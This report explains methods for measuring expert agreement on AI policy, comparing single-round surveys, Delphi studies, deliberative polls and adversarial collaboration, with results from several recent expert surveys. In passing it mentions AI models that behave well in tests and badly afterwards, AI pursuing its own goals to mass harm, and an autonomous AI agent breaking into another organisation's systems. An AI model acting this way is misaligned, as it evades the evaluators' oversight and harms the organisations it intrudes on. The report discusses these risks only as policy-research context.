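# Structured methods for finding where AI experts agree on policy

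## What it means for experts to agree on a policy, and four ways to find out

Expert elicitation is any structured procedure for collecting experts' judgments so that researchers can compare and combine them. Researchers use it when direct evidence is thin and a decision has to be made before more is available. Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is such a case, because governments are choosing now which systems to regulate and how, and the technology changes faster than anyone can study its effects. Legislators therefore rely on what experts think, which is hard to establish. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, urges the field's leading research conference to lead the effort because he knows of no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. After he drafted the paper, the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI,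 but he thought its exact function was still unclear.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "agree" means. Suppose legislators are considering whether an AI developer should need government approval before releasing a powerful new model. One expert, a law professor, says yes, and another, a machine-learning engineer, says no. A tally would show one for and one against, but it would leave out why they differ, which is what legislators most need to know.

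### Three ways to differ

They may be answering different questions. The professor takes "approval" to mean a filing, in which the developer sends its safety tests to an agency and may release the model if the agency raises no objection within thirty days. The engineer takes it to mean something like a drug licence, with long trials and no release until an official signs. "Powerful" is also ambiguous, since the professor may mean the handful of largest models in the world and the engineer any model that can write working software. If the professor would reject the licence and the engineer would accept the filing, they never disagreed about policy. Theirs was a verbal disagreement, one that disappears once both sides use the key words in the same sense.

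Even careful people can disagree partly because they read the same words differently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig spent part of a long dispute about human reasoning on the word "and". Kahneman had found that people asked to guess how many women of a certain description were "bank tellers and active feminists" gave higher numbers, on average, than other people gave for "bank tellers" alone. That is an error if the phrase means women who are both. Hertwig replied that some people might take it to mean women who are either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" covers everyone in both groups. In his own study, 30% of the participants who saw the phrase asked, unprompted, which meaning to use (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Clarifying the wording changed what the two men disagreed about but did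 not end the dispute.

Surveys of AI experts have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk, and treats differences that come from misunderstood definitions as "artificial disagreement", to be removed before interpreting the rest. Experts who understand a question differently can also appear to agree, which is harder to notice. If the professor and the engineer had both ticked yes, a survey would have recorded agreement between someone who wants a thirty-day filing and someone who wants a licence.

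Suppose now that the two agree the proposal under discussion is the licence, but still disagree about it. The professor expects that testing before release would catch most dangerous models. The engineer expects the tests to miss the dangers that matter and the delay to push developers abroad. This is an empirical disagreement, a dispute about facts or predictions. Evidence could settle it in principle, but some of that evidence would arrive only after the law had passed or an accident had happened.

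Bommasani describes a current example. Many proposals apply only to models above some threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. The Biden administration's executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Some researchers think such thresholds are desirable if governments implement them well. Others think compute is such a poor proxy for risk that governments should avoid using it, and a third group would use it only in combination with closer measures of danger. Researchers can study how well compute tracks danger. Our two experts could also clarify their disagreement by making conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated event happens. Each might write down how many serious accidents to expect over five years if the licence becomes law, and how many if it does not.

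Finally, suppose both believe that a licence would delay useful models by six months and cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The professor thinks the lower risk justifies the delay. The engineer thinks the delay would do too much harm to sick people and small firms, or that no official should have a veto over what people publish, whatever the accident rate. This is a normative disagreement, a dispute about values or about who ought to do what, and no further test of any model will resolve it. Bommasani treats whether it is good to regulate AI at present as this kind of disagreement, a matter of "broader ideological stances", and hopes for scientific consensus only on narrower matters such as which evaluations to trust.

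Murray Turoff, a systems analyst who worked on group surveys from the late 1960s, went further in his chapter of Linstone and Turoff (1975), *The Delphi Method*. He argued that on a policy issue there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". He thought an analyst could estimate what an option would do, but if the estimate settled the matter for everyone, it would no longer be a policy issue. He wanted anyone running a study to find out whether a split came from uncertainty about consequences or from differing self-interests. "Interests" is sometimes a more accurate word than "values", for instance if the engineer works for a company that the licence would bind.

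Real disputes mix all three, and it makes sense to separate them in the order above. Nobody can measure a gap in predictions until both sides are predicting the effects of the same rule, and nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement is about values until each side has said what it expects to happen. Even then, predictions and values may be hard to separate, because a person who dislikes regulation will often also expect it to fail. Kahneman, in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, thought that people normally start from the conclusion: "People believe the reasons because they believe in the conclusion." If so, an expert who loses the empirical argument may keep the same vote and find another reason for it.

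### Four things people call consensus

"Consensus" also needs a definition, because it can mean that most experts support a policy or that their answers are close together. Suppose a panel (the people whose judgments a study collects) has ten experts, who rate the licence from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). If six rate it 5 and four rate it 1, most of the panel supports the licence, but their answers are almost as far apart as possible. If all ten rate it 3, their answers are identical, but none of them supports it.

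Majority support and closeness therefore need different measures. For support, researchers choose a consensus threshold, the share of a panel that must fall on the same side for its answers to count as agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study of European AI governance, reports a high level of consensus only where that share is more than 80%. For closeness, a common measure is the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the ordered answers, which is central to *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967). The range is 4 in the panel that split six to four, the widest this scale allows, and 0 in the panel of threes.

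Answers can also converge, meaning that they move closer together during a study. If five experts start at 1 and five at 5, and they shift to 2 and 4 after reading one another's comments, the interquartile range halves even though nobody has changed sides. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reported pronounced convergence in most exercises of this type. Some of that may be learning, and some may come from the procedure. Helmer-Hirschberg had the people outside the middle range defend their answers or think again, and moving to the middle takes less work than writing a defence. Agreement can also increase because people leave. Turoff warned that when a study neglects a strong minority view, the dissenters often drop out, and the agreement that remains is "artificial".

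A panel can agree and still be wrong. If ten experts all forecast no serious accidents and one happens, they are wrong, however narrow their range was. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a review from the same institute that had developed the multi-round survey, judged the usual version of it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. If he was correct, convergence in such a survey is no evidence of accuracy. For a policy, "right" has a clear sense only for the predictions that go into it. Events can show whether the licence cut accidents, but not whether one point of risk was worth six months of delay.

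Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that has built up over time. By that standard, even a unanimous vote would not qualify if the evidence behind it were weak. The definition also allows experts to agree on a method while disagreeing about what it will show. He cites the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of the evidence, which found broad agreement that researchers should judge the dangers of openly available AI by "marginal" risk, the risk that openness adds, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

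### Letters and hearings

Most of what the public hears about expert opinion comes from open letters and testimony, and neither measures agreement in any of these senses. People who sign a letter select themselves, and nobody counts those who declined. Suppose 500 researchers sign a letter in favour of licensing. If the organisers wrote to 600 people, that shows strong support among those asked. If 20,000 received the letter, only 2.5% signed, and the other 19,500 may have disagreed, disliked one sentence, or never opened the email. The text is also fixed, so an engineer who would accept a thirty-day filing instead has no way to say so.

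Hearings tend to make experts look more divided than they are, whereas letters can make the same experts look united. Legislators choose the witnesses, often so that each side has its own, and a panel of two for and two against looks like an even split whether the field is divided 50–50 or 95–5. Both are still good places to find arguments, since a single witness can raise an objection that no questionnaire included.

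Structured studies suffer from self-selection as well. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts to their study, and 22 answered the first questionnaire, about one in nine. But the paper includes these numbers and a breakdown of who answered (eight academics, two people from industry), so readers can discount the result accordingly. A letter shows how many people signed but not how many were asked.

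### The methods

Four kinds of method do better, and they differ mainly in who answers and what respondents learn from one another.

| Method | Who answers | Do they see one another's reasons? | May they revise? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-round survey | Experts | No | No | The share who support each proposal, and how far apart the answers lie |
| Delphi study | Experts; in a Policy Delphi, also advocates with a stake in the issue | Usually, in writing and without names | Usually, between rounds | Ratings after revision, with reasons; in a Policy Delphi, a map of the options and the objections to them |
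| Deliberative poll | A random sample of the public | Yes, in moderated groups | Yes, the same questions come before and after | How opinion shifts once people have had time and information |
| Adversarial collaboration | Two or more experts who disagree, often with a neutral arbiter | Yes, directly | Yes, though few do | A joint test, and a joint account of what remains in dispute |

Conditional forecasts have no row in the table because they are a kind of question that a survey or a Delphi study can include and that two adversaries can ask each other.

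A deliberative poll samples the public, not experts. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers first poll a random, representative sample, then bring its members together for a weekend and send them balanced briefing materials. Small groups with trained moderators work out questions to put to competing experts and politicians, and at the end everyone answers the original poll again. The result doesn't show what AI researchers believe, but the method belongs here because part of the dispute is normative, and an engineer's training gives her no obvious claim to a bigger say than anyone else in how much delay a little safety is worth.

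The Delphi study is the oldest of the named methods. It came out of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with close ties to the American military, where Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an attack on the United States would take, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) states that the aim was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group through repeated questionnaires, with controlled feedback between rounds. Anonymity was part of the design from early on, so that nobody would defer to a famous name or cling to a position to save face.

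Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 and published an account of it in 1970. It kept the Delphi method's anonymity but dropped its aim of consensus. He thought its sponsors wanted a group to set out every option, with the best case for and against each, but not to make the decision for them. He noted that some sponsors might even ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to Participedia. He objected that ordinary opinion polls pick up impressions of headlines, because most citizens have little reason to study an issue closely. He wanted to know what people would think if they had a proper chance to consider the issue.

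Kahneman's version of adversarial collaboration grew out of a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about how to explain an effect they were both studying. They took turns designing experiments meant to refute the other's theory, but whoever lost a round found within minutes a reason why the result had been compatible with their theory all along. Kahneman still preferred this to the usual exchange of hostile papers, which he called "angry science", and he later wrote a protocol for it, unaware that Latham and Locke had run something similar in 1988. In the version that Mellers and colleagues published, the two sides try to name in advance the results that would change their minds, and an arbiter records their predictions. In AI policy debates, this is called looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's view on the main dispute. Under the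 protocol, both sides also accept before they begin that the first study will be inconclusive.

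## Single-round surveys of support for policies

In a single-round survey, each expert responds once. Researchers draw up a list of people they consider experts and email them a set of proposals, usually in the form "AI companies should do X". Respondents rate each proposal on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers report the share who chose one of the top two points. Respondents never see one another's answers, so the results reflect their views before any debate among them.

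The researchers' choices about whom to invite, which proposals to include and how to word them can all affect the share of respondents who agree with a proposal. Respondents can often answer "I don't know", so the share also depends on whether those answers are counted. If 40 of 50 people agree with a proposal, two disagree and eight don't know, then 80% agree when the eight are counted and 95% when they aren't.

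### Fifty practices for AI companies

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used this procedure in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* to find out what experts wanted from "AGI labs". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers used "AGI labs" to mean companies trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

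The researchers invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI labs, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. The questionnaire had 50 statements, 20 of them optional. The researchers drew the statements from what labs already did or had announced, from the literature, and from conversations with colleagues. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement.

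The panel agreed with nearly everything. More than half of the respondents supported 49 of the 50 practices, and the average practice had the support of 85%. Of the 2,285 ratings they gave, only 4.5% expressed disagreement. Seven practices reached 98%, which in most cases meant 50 people out of 51:

- assessing a model's risks before releasing it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits
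- hiring outsiders to attack it and find its flaws ("red teaming")
- restricting how people can use it
- monitoring how they do use it
- checking research for potential harms before publishing it

Telling other labs before deploying a powerful model was the only practice without majority support, at 42%. Just 13% disagreed with it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Enterprise risk management, a standard corporate method for tracking risks across a whole organisation, got 57%, but a quarter of the panel answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents didn't know what it was and that the survey should have explained it better. Low support in this survey often meant that respondents were unsure about a practice, and rarely that they opposed it.

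The researchers thought their list probably leaned towards people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. The paper's two evaluators for the Unjournal, a project that publishes reviews of research, rated it highly but warned of possible sampling bias and noted that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from carrying it out.

### Later surveys

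Schuett also led a larger survey on a narrower subject. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, asked about points fixed in advance above which a developer must take extra precautions. (These thresholds are unrelated to consensus thresholds.) A threshold might be an amount of training compute, a capability, or an estimated probability and severity of harm. The survey also covered "red lines", capabilities that are unacceptable whatever precautions the developer takes.

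The researchers invited 379 people, most of them from a network of experts that advises the OECD. The survey ran in September and October 2024, with three deadline extensions, and 166 people took part. All 98 statements were optional, and the number of people rating them fell from about 160 near the beginning to about 114 at the end. The researchers mostly reported average scores, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree").

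Respondents wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and governments can enforce (1.46). They were much less sure whether any threshold should use training compute (0.28), and no other statement had a wider spread of answers. They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were mildly against governments doing so alone (−0.42). They favored panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08).

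*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people in national security by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional contacts, asked respondents to suggest others, and collected 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The institute paid them $150 each to answer more than 70 questions. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

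One question listed possible red lines for military and government AI and asked which ones respondents would propose. Nearly all (96%) chose the rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% would bar AI from controlling nuclear command systems on its own. Fewer chose bans on AI starting military actions that could escalate between states (70%), lethal force without human authorisation (56%), and AI in mass surveillance (52%).

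At the launch event, which Mauro (2026) describes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili pointed out that the survey closed just before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which an autonomous AI agent broke into another organisation's systems. Opinion may have changed since. The results also depend on who was asked. Of the roughly 25 respondents who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 70% thought AI already made bioweapons more likely or would within three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the same event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

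The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, had the largest panel, but it measured expectations rather than support for policies. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expect AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and that only 5% expect regulators and courts to keep up with the technology. They conclude that experts agree governance is failing.

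The agreement among experts in CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, is about what they expect to happen. The questionnaire has a section headed "Policy questions", but none of its fourteen questions asks which policies the respondent wants. One asks how likely it is that a binding treaty on the most advanced AI, with some means of verification, will be in force by 2035. Experts who support such a treaty and experts who oppose it could both answer "very unlikely". Respondents also thought a deal between the US and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, but that doesn't mean they would prefer it to a UN process. Like the much larger survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, CFR's survey mainly collects forecasts, so it isn't evidence that experts support regulation.

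### Does agreement fall as proposals get more specific?

Experts who all want labs to "assess risks before release" might disagree once a proposal specifies a number, an enforcer or a cost. None of these researchers tested this by giving half the panel a vague version of a proposal and the other half a precise one. The best available substitute is to compare related items within each survey.

| Survey | Broader item | Narrower item |
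|---|---|---|
| Schuett, Choi and colleagues | Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds: 1.56 | Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges: 0.62 |
| Schuett, Choi and colleagues | Governments should be able to enforce thresholds: 1.46 | Governments alone should set them: −0.42 |
| Schuett, Choi and colleagues | Companies should look harder at a system that exceeds a risk threshold: 1.49 | A strict rule, such as a ban on release, should apply to it: 0.00 |
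| Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues | Labs should report accidents to the state and to other labs: 96% | Labs should notify the state before deploying a powerful model: 73% |
| Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues | Labs should assess risks before release: 98% | Labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities: 92% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Some kind of standard should cover AI cyber risks: 93% | Most popular single kind of standard: 36% |

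Numbers seem to reduce agreement. A third of respondents to the thresholds survey neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest neutral share for any statement. They also rejected a single compute threshold (−0.53). That score is hard to interpret because someone who wants several thresholds would also reject a single one, but support for two or more was also weak (0.24). The clearest case is the national security survey, which asked how much risk of an AI catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third (35%) put the limit below 1%, 26% put it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

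Support varied among proposals that gave the state a role. In 2023, 96% wanted labs to report accidents to "appropriate state actors" and to one another, so respondents did not object to state involvement in itself. Support was lower when the state would be told about a model before its release (73%) or keep a register of large training runs (78%). Schuett and colleagues, who had deliberately not specified a state body, guessed that respondents were unsure which one would be appropriate. The split over cyber rules was also about form. Of the 42 people who answered the question on cyber rules, about 15 wanted federal minimum rules combined with sector-specific rules, 13 wanted only sector-specific rules, and 11 wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

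Support did not fall as expected for more expensive measures. Pausing development is probably the most expensive measure on the 2023 list, and 92% supported it. In the thresholds survey, pausing after a system crosses a red line scored 1.27, about the same as merely notifying the government (1.26). The wording may explain this. In 2023 the labs were to pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, and each respondent could decide what was sufficient. Crossing a red line is unacceptable by definition, so it would be odd to accept the red line but oppose a pause. When the trigger was an ordinary capability threshold and the company could not find adequate precautions, support for a pause fell to 0.83. Similarly, 96% of the 2023 panel thought "a significant fraction" of lab employees should work on safety, but the item did not specify the fraction. No item in either survey stated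 how long a pause would last or what it would cost, so the results don't show whether that information would change support.

Specific wording doesn't always reduce support. The rule on nuclear weapons is very precise, and it got the highest support of any red line in its survey. It would also change little, since American policy already keeps launch decisions away from AI. The two least popular red lines, on lethal force and surveillance, match the restrictions that contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over in early 2026. Support may depend less on how precise a rule is than on whether it would take away something that someone currently wants, but two survey items are weak evidence for that.

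Answers from people whose employers would bear the burden of these policies give some further support. In 2023, lab employees agreed more than academics with the list as a whole (1.54 against 1.16 on the same scale of −2 to +2). But they agreed less with pausing (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else) and with notifying the state before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics). With such small groups, no difference on a single practice was statistically significant. The thresholds survey found a gap about as large as the one on notification. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select models for closer examination (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The researchers singled out this gap because it was among the largest across 98 statements, so some of it may be due to chance.

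### Why rating scales inflate agreement

The most direct evidence comes from a survey in which respondents judged each of five policies in two ways. For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) contacted 454 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026, and 54 answered. The policies were government regulation, digital watermarks, media literacy, enforcement by platforms, and technical detection of fakes.

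The experts first rated how effective each of the five policies was, from 1 to 7, and between 63% and 74% of the panel gave each policy a 5 or more. They then disagreed when they ranked the policies from most to least effective. Government regulation came first for 30% of them and last for 15%. They were even more divided on media literacy, which 26% ranked first and 24% ranked last.

Experts can support all five policies and still disagree about their order, because an expert can give every policy a 6 but can put only one first. The average ranks would run from 1 to 5 if everyone had the same order, and would all be close to 3 if the orders had nothing in common. The actual averages ran from 2.98 to 3.28. (Complete rankings of five items must average exactly 3 overall, and these average slightly more, so some respondents must have tied policies or skipped them.) Loth and colleagues had expected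 one camp favoring technical fixes and another favoring regulation, but they found that respondents thought every policy would help somewhat and disagreed about which should come first.

Rating scales inflate agreement mainly because respondents don't have to choose between items. Supporting outside audits doesn't limit how strongly they can support red teaming. An expert who "strongly agrees" with forty practices may think a small lab could afford only ten of them, and the answers would not show which ten. A regulator with limited staff and one bill to pass therefore can't tell from the ratings where to start.

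People also tend to agree with statements put to them, especially when they answer quickly and have no strong view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. All fifty statements in the 2023 survey proposed that labs do something, or refrain from something, for the sake of safety, so a respondent who agreed out of habit would give the same answers as one who wanted strict oversight. The usual remedy is to reverse some of the statements, for example "Labs may release a model without an outside audit", and see whether the same people agree with both versions. Nobody did that in these surveys, so the size of the effect is unknown. Acquiescence can't explain all the results, since respondents to the thresholds survey rejected the idea that companies should set their own limits.

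Vague wording adds to the problem because people can endorse the same sentence for opposite reasons, as the professor and the engineer might with "approval". One of the most popular statements about thresholds was that they should be "future-proof" (1.47). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this can mean either that thresholds should survive technological change or that governments should update them often. Similarly, some respondents may have read "enforceable" as a property of the threshold, for instance that an inspector could check it, and others as a call for new legal powers.

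The 2023 statements also did not specify when labs should adopt a practice, and the researchers thought some respondents may have taken them to mean "now" and others "as we approach AGI". Someone who thinks AGI is decades away gives up very little by agreeing to the second reading.

### Making respondents choose

There are three common ways to add a trade-off to a survey question, and the recent surveys used all of them on a few questions. Each can mislead in a different way.

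Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found the three-way split on cyber rules with a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick one option. The 36% who chose the combined model are only those who like it best. Many who chose sector rules might also accept it, so its real support is somewhere between 36% and 93%. Rating scales tend to overstate support, and forced choices tend to understate it. Asking "which of these could you accept?" after "which do you prefer?" would narrow the range.

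A forced-choice question also has to leave out any middle option that lets respondents avoid the trade-off. When the same researchers asked about the trade-off between the speed of AI development and safety, they included a "balanced" option, and 38% chose it, while 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The 38% may sincerely believe that a balance is possible, but it is still unknown how much speed or safety they would give up.

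Ranking, as in the disinformation survey, shows respondents' priorities but does not show whether they think the options are any good, since an expert who considers all five useless can still rank them. Ranking and rating work best together, and adding a ranking question to a rating survey takes respondents perhaps another minute.

Dividing a fixed budget lets people show how much more they want one thing than another. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave each respondent 100 points of imaginary funding to divide among six areas in which AI combines with another technology. An even split would be about 17 points each. AI with software and cybersecurity averaged 22, and the other five averaged within two points of an even share. The researchers checked whether strong preferences had cancelled out in the averages and found that most people had spread their points widely. These experts may have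 had no strong preferences, or an even spread may just have been the easiest way to fill in six boxes in a long questionnaire.

None of the surveys include a policy's drawbacks in the question. For example, a questionnaire could ask the professor and the engineer from the earlier example whether they would support the licence if it delayed each new model by one month, six months or two years. If the professor first says no at two years and the engineer at six months, they agree on a licence that takes a month. If the engineer says no even to a month, the engineer objects to something other than the length of the delay. Answering these questions takes longer than ticking "somewhat agree", and somebody has to work out plausible delays beforehand, which may be why researchers who want to cover fifty practices don't ask them.

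### What broad support can tell a regulator

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement in their own survey, but called this "a feature, not a bug". In their view, companies first try out practices, then best practices emerge, then standards bodies write them down, and finally some become law. They meant the survey to help best practices emerge by showing which ideas already had enough support to be worth working out in detail.

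Single-round surveys can help a regulator choosing among fifty ideas see which ones would meet strong opposition. For that purpose, the share who disagree matters more than the share who agree. None of the 51 respondents opposed assessing risks before release, and one opposed outside audits. Respondents' tendency to agree may have hidden a few objections, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large hostile group, particularly when half of the panel worked for the companies that would have to comply. Similarly, at least 39 of the 42 people who answered the question on cyber rules picked some kind of standard. A legislator could fairly tell colleagues that these experts want some action on the issue.

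Even if experts will not oppose a policy, others may. The lab employees surveyed in 2023 answered for themselves and not for their employers, who have lawyers and lobbyists and would see the draft text. The people a rule would affect can also oppose it despite mild average support. On average, respondents to the thresholds survey favoured using training compute to decide which models need closer examination (0.68), but private-sector respondents, whose companies would have to do the reporting, leaned slightly against it.

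## Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds

In a Delphi study, each expert answers, reads an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answers again, usually for two or three rounds. A single-round survey can't show whether an expert would keep the same view after reading the best objection to it, because respondents never learn what the others think. The final answers in a Delphi study may be better considered than a survey's, but some experts may have changed theirs to fit in. Researchers have argued since at least the 1970s about how much of the agreement comes from conformity.

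### How the rounds work

In the first round, every expert answers alone and gives reasons. Suppose the question is how likely a serious accident is in the five years after the licence from the earlier example becomes law. The professor answers 5%, because testing before release would catch most dangerous models. The engineer answers 20%, because some models behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

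The researchers then chart the answers, remove the names from the comments and send both to the whole panel. In the second round, each expert can see where their own answer lies and what the others wrote, and can keep or change their answer. The professor hadn't considered models that behave differently in tests, and moves up to 10%. The engineer learns from a comment that the licence would also require monitoring after release, and moves down to 15%. The gap between them has shrunk from 15 points to 5 because each learned something, but the final numbers would be the same if they had moved only because the chart showed each of them at the edge of the group.

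Later rounds repeat the second one using the latest answers, so researchers need a rule for stopping. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, continue until answers stop changing, or stop once the panel reaches a consensus threshold. Stopping at a threshold overstates agreement, because researchers end the study as soon as the panel agrees enough but keep questioning a panel that still disagrees.

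Anonymity is meant to stop panellists from deferring to famous names or clinging to a position to save face, but it also means that nobody has to defend a careless comment.

Feedback is meant to keep useful points from being missed, as they can be in a discussion where some people talk more than others. A written summary gives every panellist the others' reasons, and it can show experts that they have understood a question differently from everyone else. This only works if the summary is good, since a panel can't weigh an argument that the researchers left out.

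### A study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran one round a month from September to November 2025. The panel came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain.

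For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new AI-specific precautions, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

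The researchers turned each set of percentages into an average severity from 1 to 5. In the example given in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, someone who answers 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic gets a score of 2.55. The five risks with the highest averages were these:

| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
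|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to cause mass harm, through misuse, accident or its own goals | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to attack others | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | A few groups gaining most of the wealth and control | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing and releasing unsafe systems | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
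| False information | AI inadvertently spreading false claims that people act on | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might have varied if a different set of similar experts had answered. They don't mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of lying inside them. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap almost completely, so the order of these two risks in the table means little. The average severity scores were even closer, ranging from 3.44 to 3.49.

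The experts also disagreed a lot, which these averages don't show. Saeri and colleagues found that they differed most over the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no track record, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel in which nearly everyone says about 20%, or one in which most say 5% and a minority say 70%.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Adding these chances together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. A disaster of one kind could also cause another. The researchers did not ask the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

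### What the experts expected from mitigations

The average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points under pragmatic mitigations. But the experts still put every risk at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The largest falls, of eight to ten percentage points, were for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, or that work on them had already begun. The higher numbers may also have had further to fall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell by about as many points.

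It's also unclear what the experts thought had caused the fall. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. If the professor imagined a licence and the engineer imagined voluntary testing, the average of their answers would not be a forecast for either policy.

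The researchers also did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones governments or companies should adopt, or what they would cost. A legislator can learn from this study that experts expect sensible precautions to cut some of the worst risks by about half, but not which precautions to choose.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked a narrower version of that question. Their RAND panel of 24 American experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising.

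This need not contradict the 2023 survey of AI labs' practices, in which 98% wanted outside audits. That survey was about what labs should do, while the RAND panel judged whether laws would be desirable and feasible. An expert could want every lab to hire auditors and still expect that a law requiring audits would fail or be badly written. The RAND panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years.

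### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked the panel to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. The panel rated users of AI, and members of the public whom AI affects indirectly, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave the public only minimal to moderate responsibility. For most risks, it gave the highest responsibility (4 or 5) to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies.

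The experts usually rated companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable, except for environmental harm, security flaws and weapons. They thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed sectors.

The experts agreed much more about extreme cases than about moderate ones. Where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the combinations of risk and group met the researchers' consensus rule, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The rule required at least 90% of ratings to be within a point of the median. A regulator could rely on the finding that the public is exposed and that large developers are responsible for addressing this. It is much less settled whether a company that rents out computing power also has a duty to act.

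### Top concerns and remaining disputes

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, and this time everyone could choose from the full list. The answers were scattered:

- weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8%
- power centralisation: 23.5%
- disinformation and influence campaigns: 22.1%
- loss of a shared sense of reality: 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities: 21.6%

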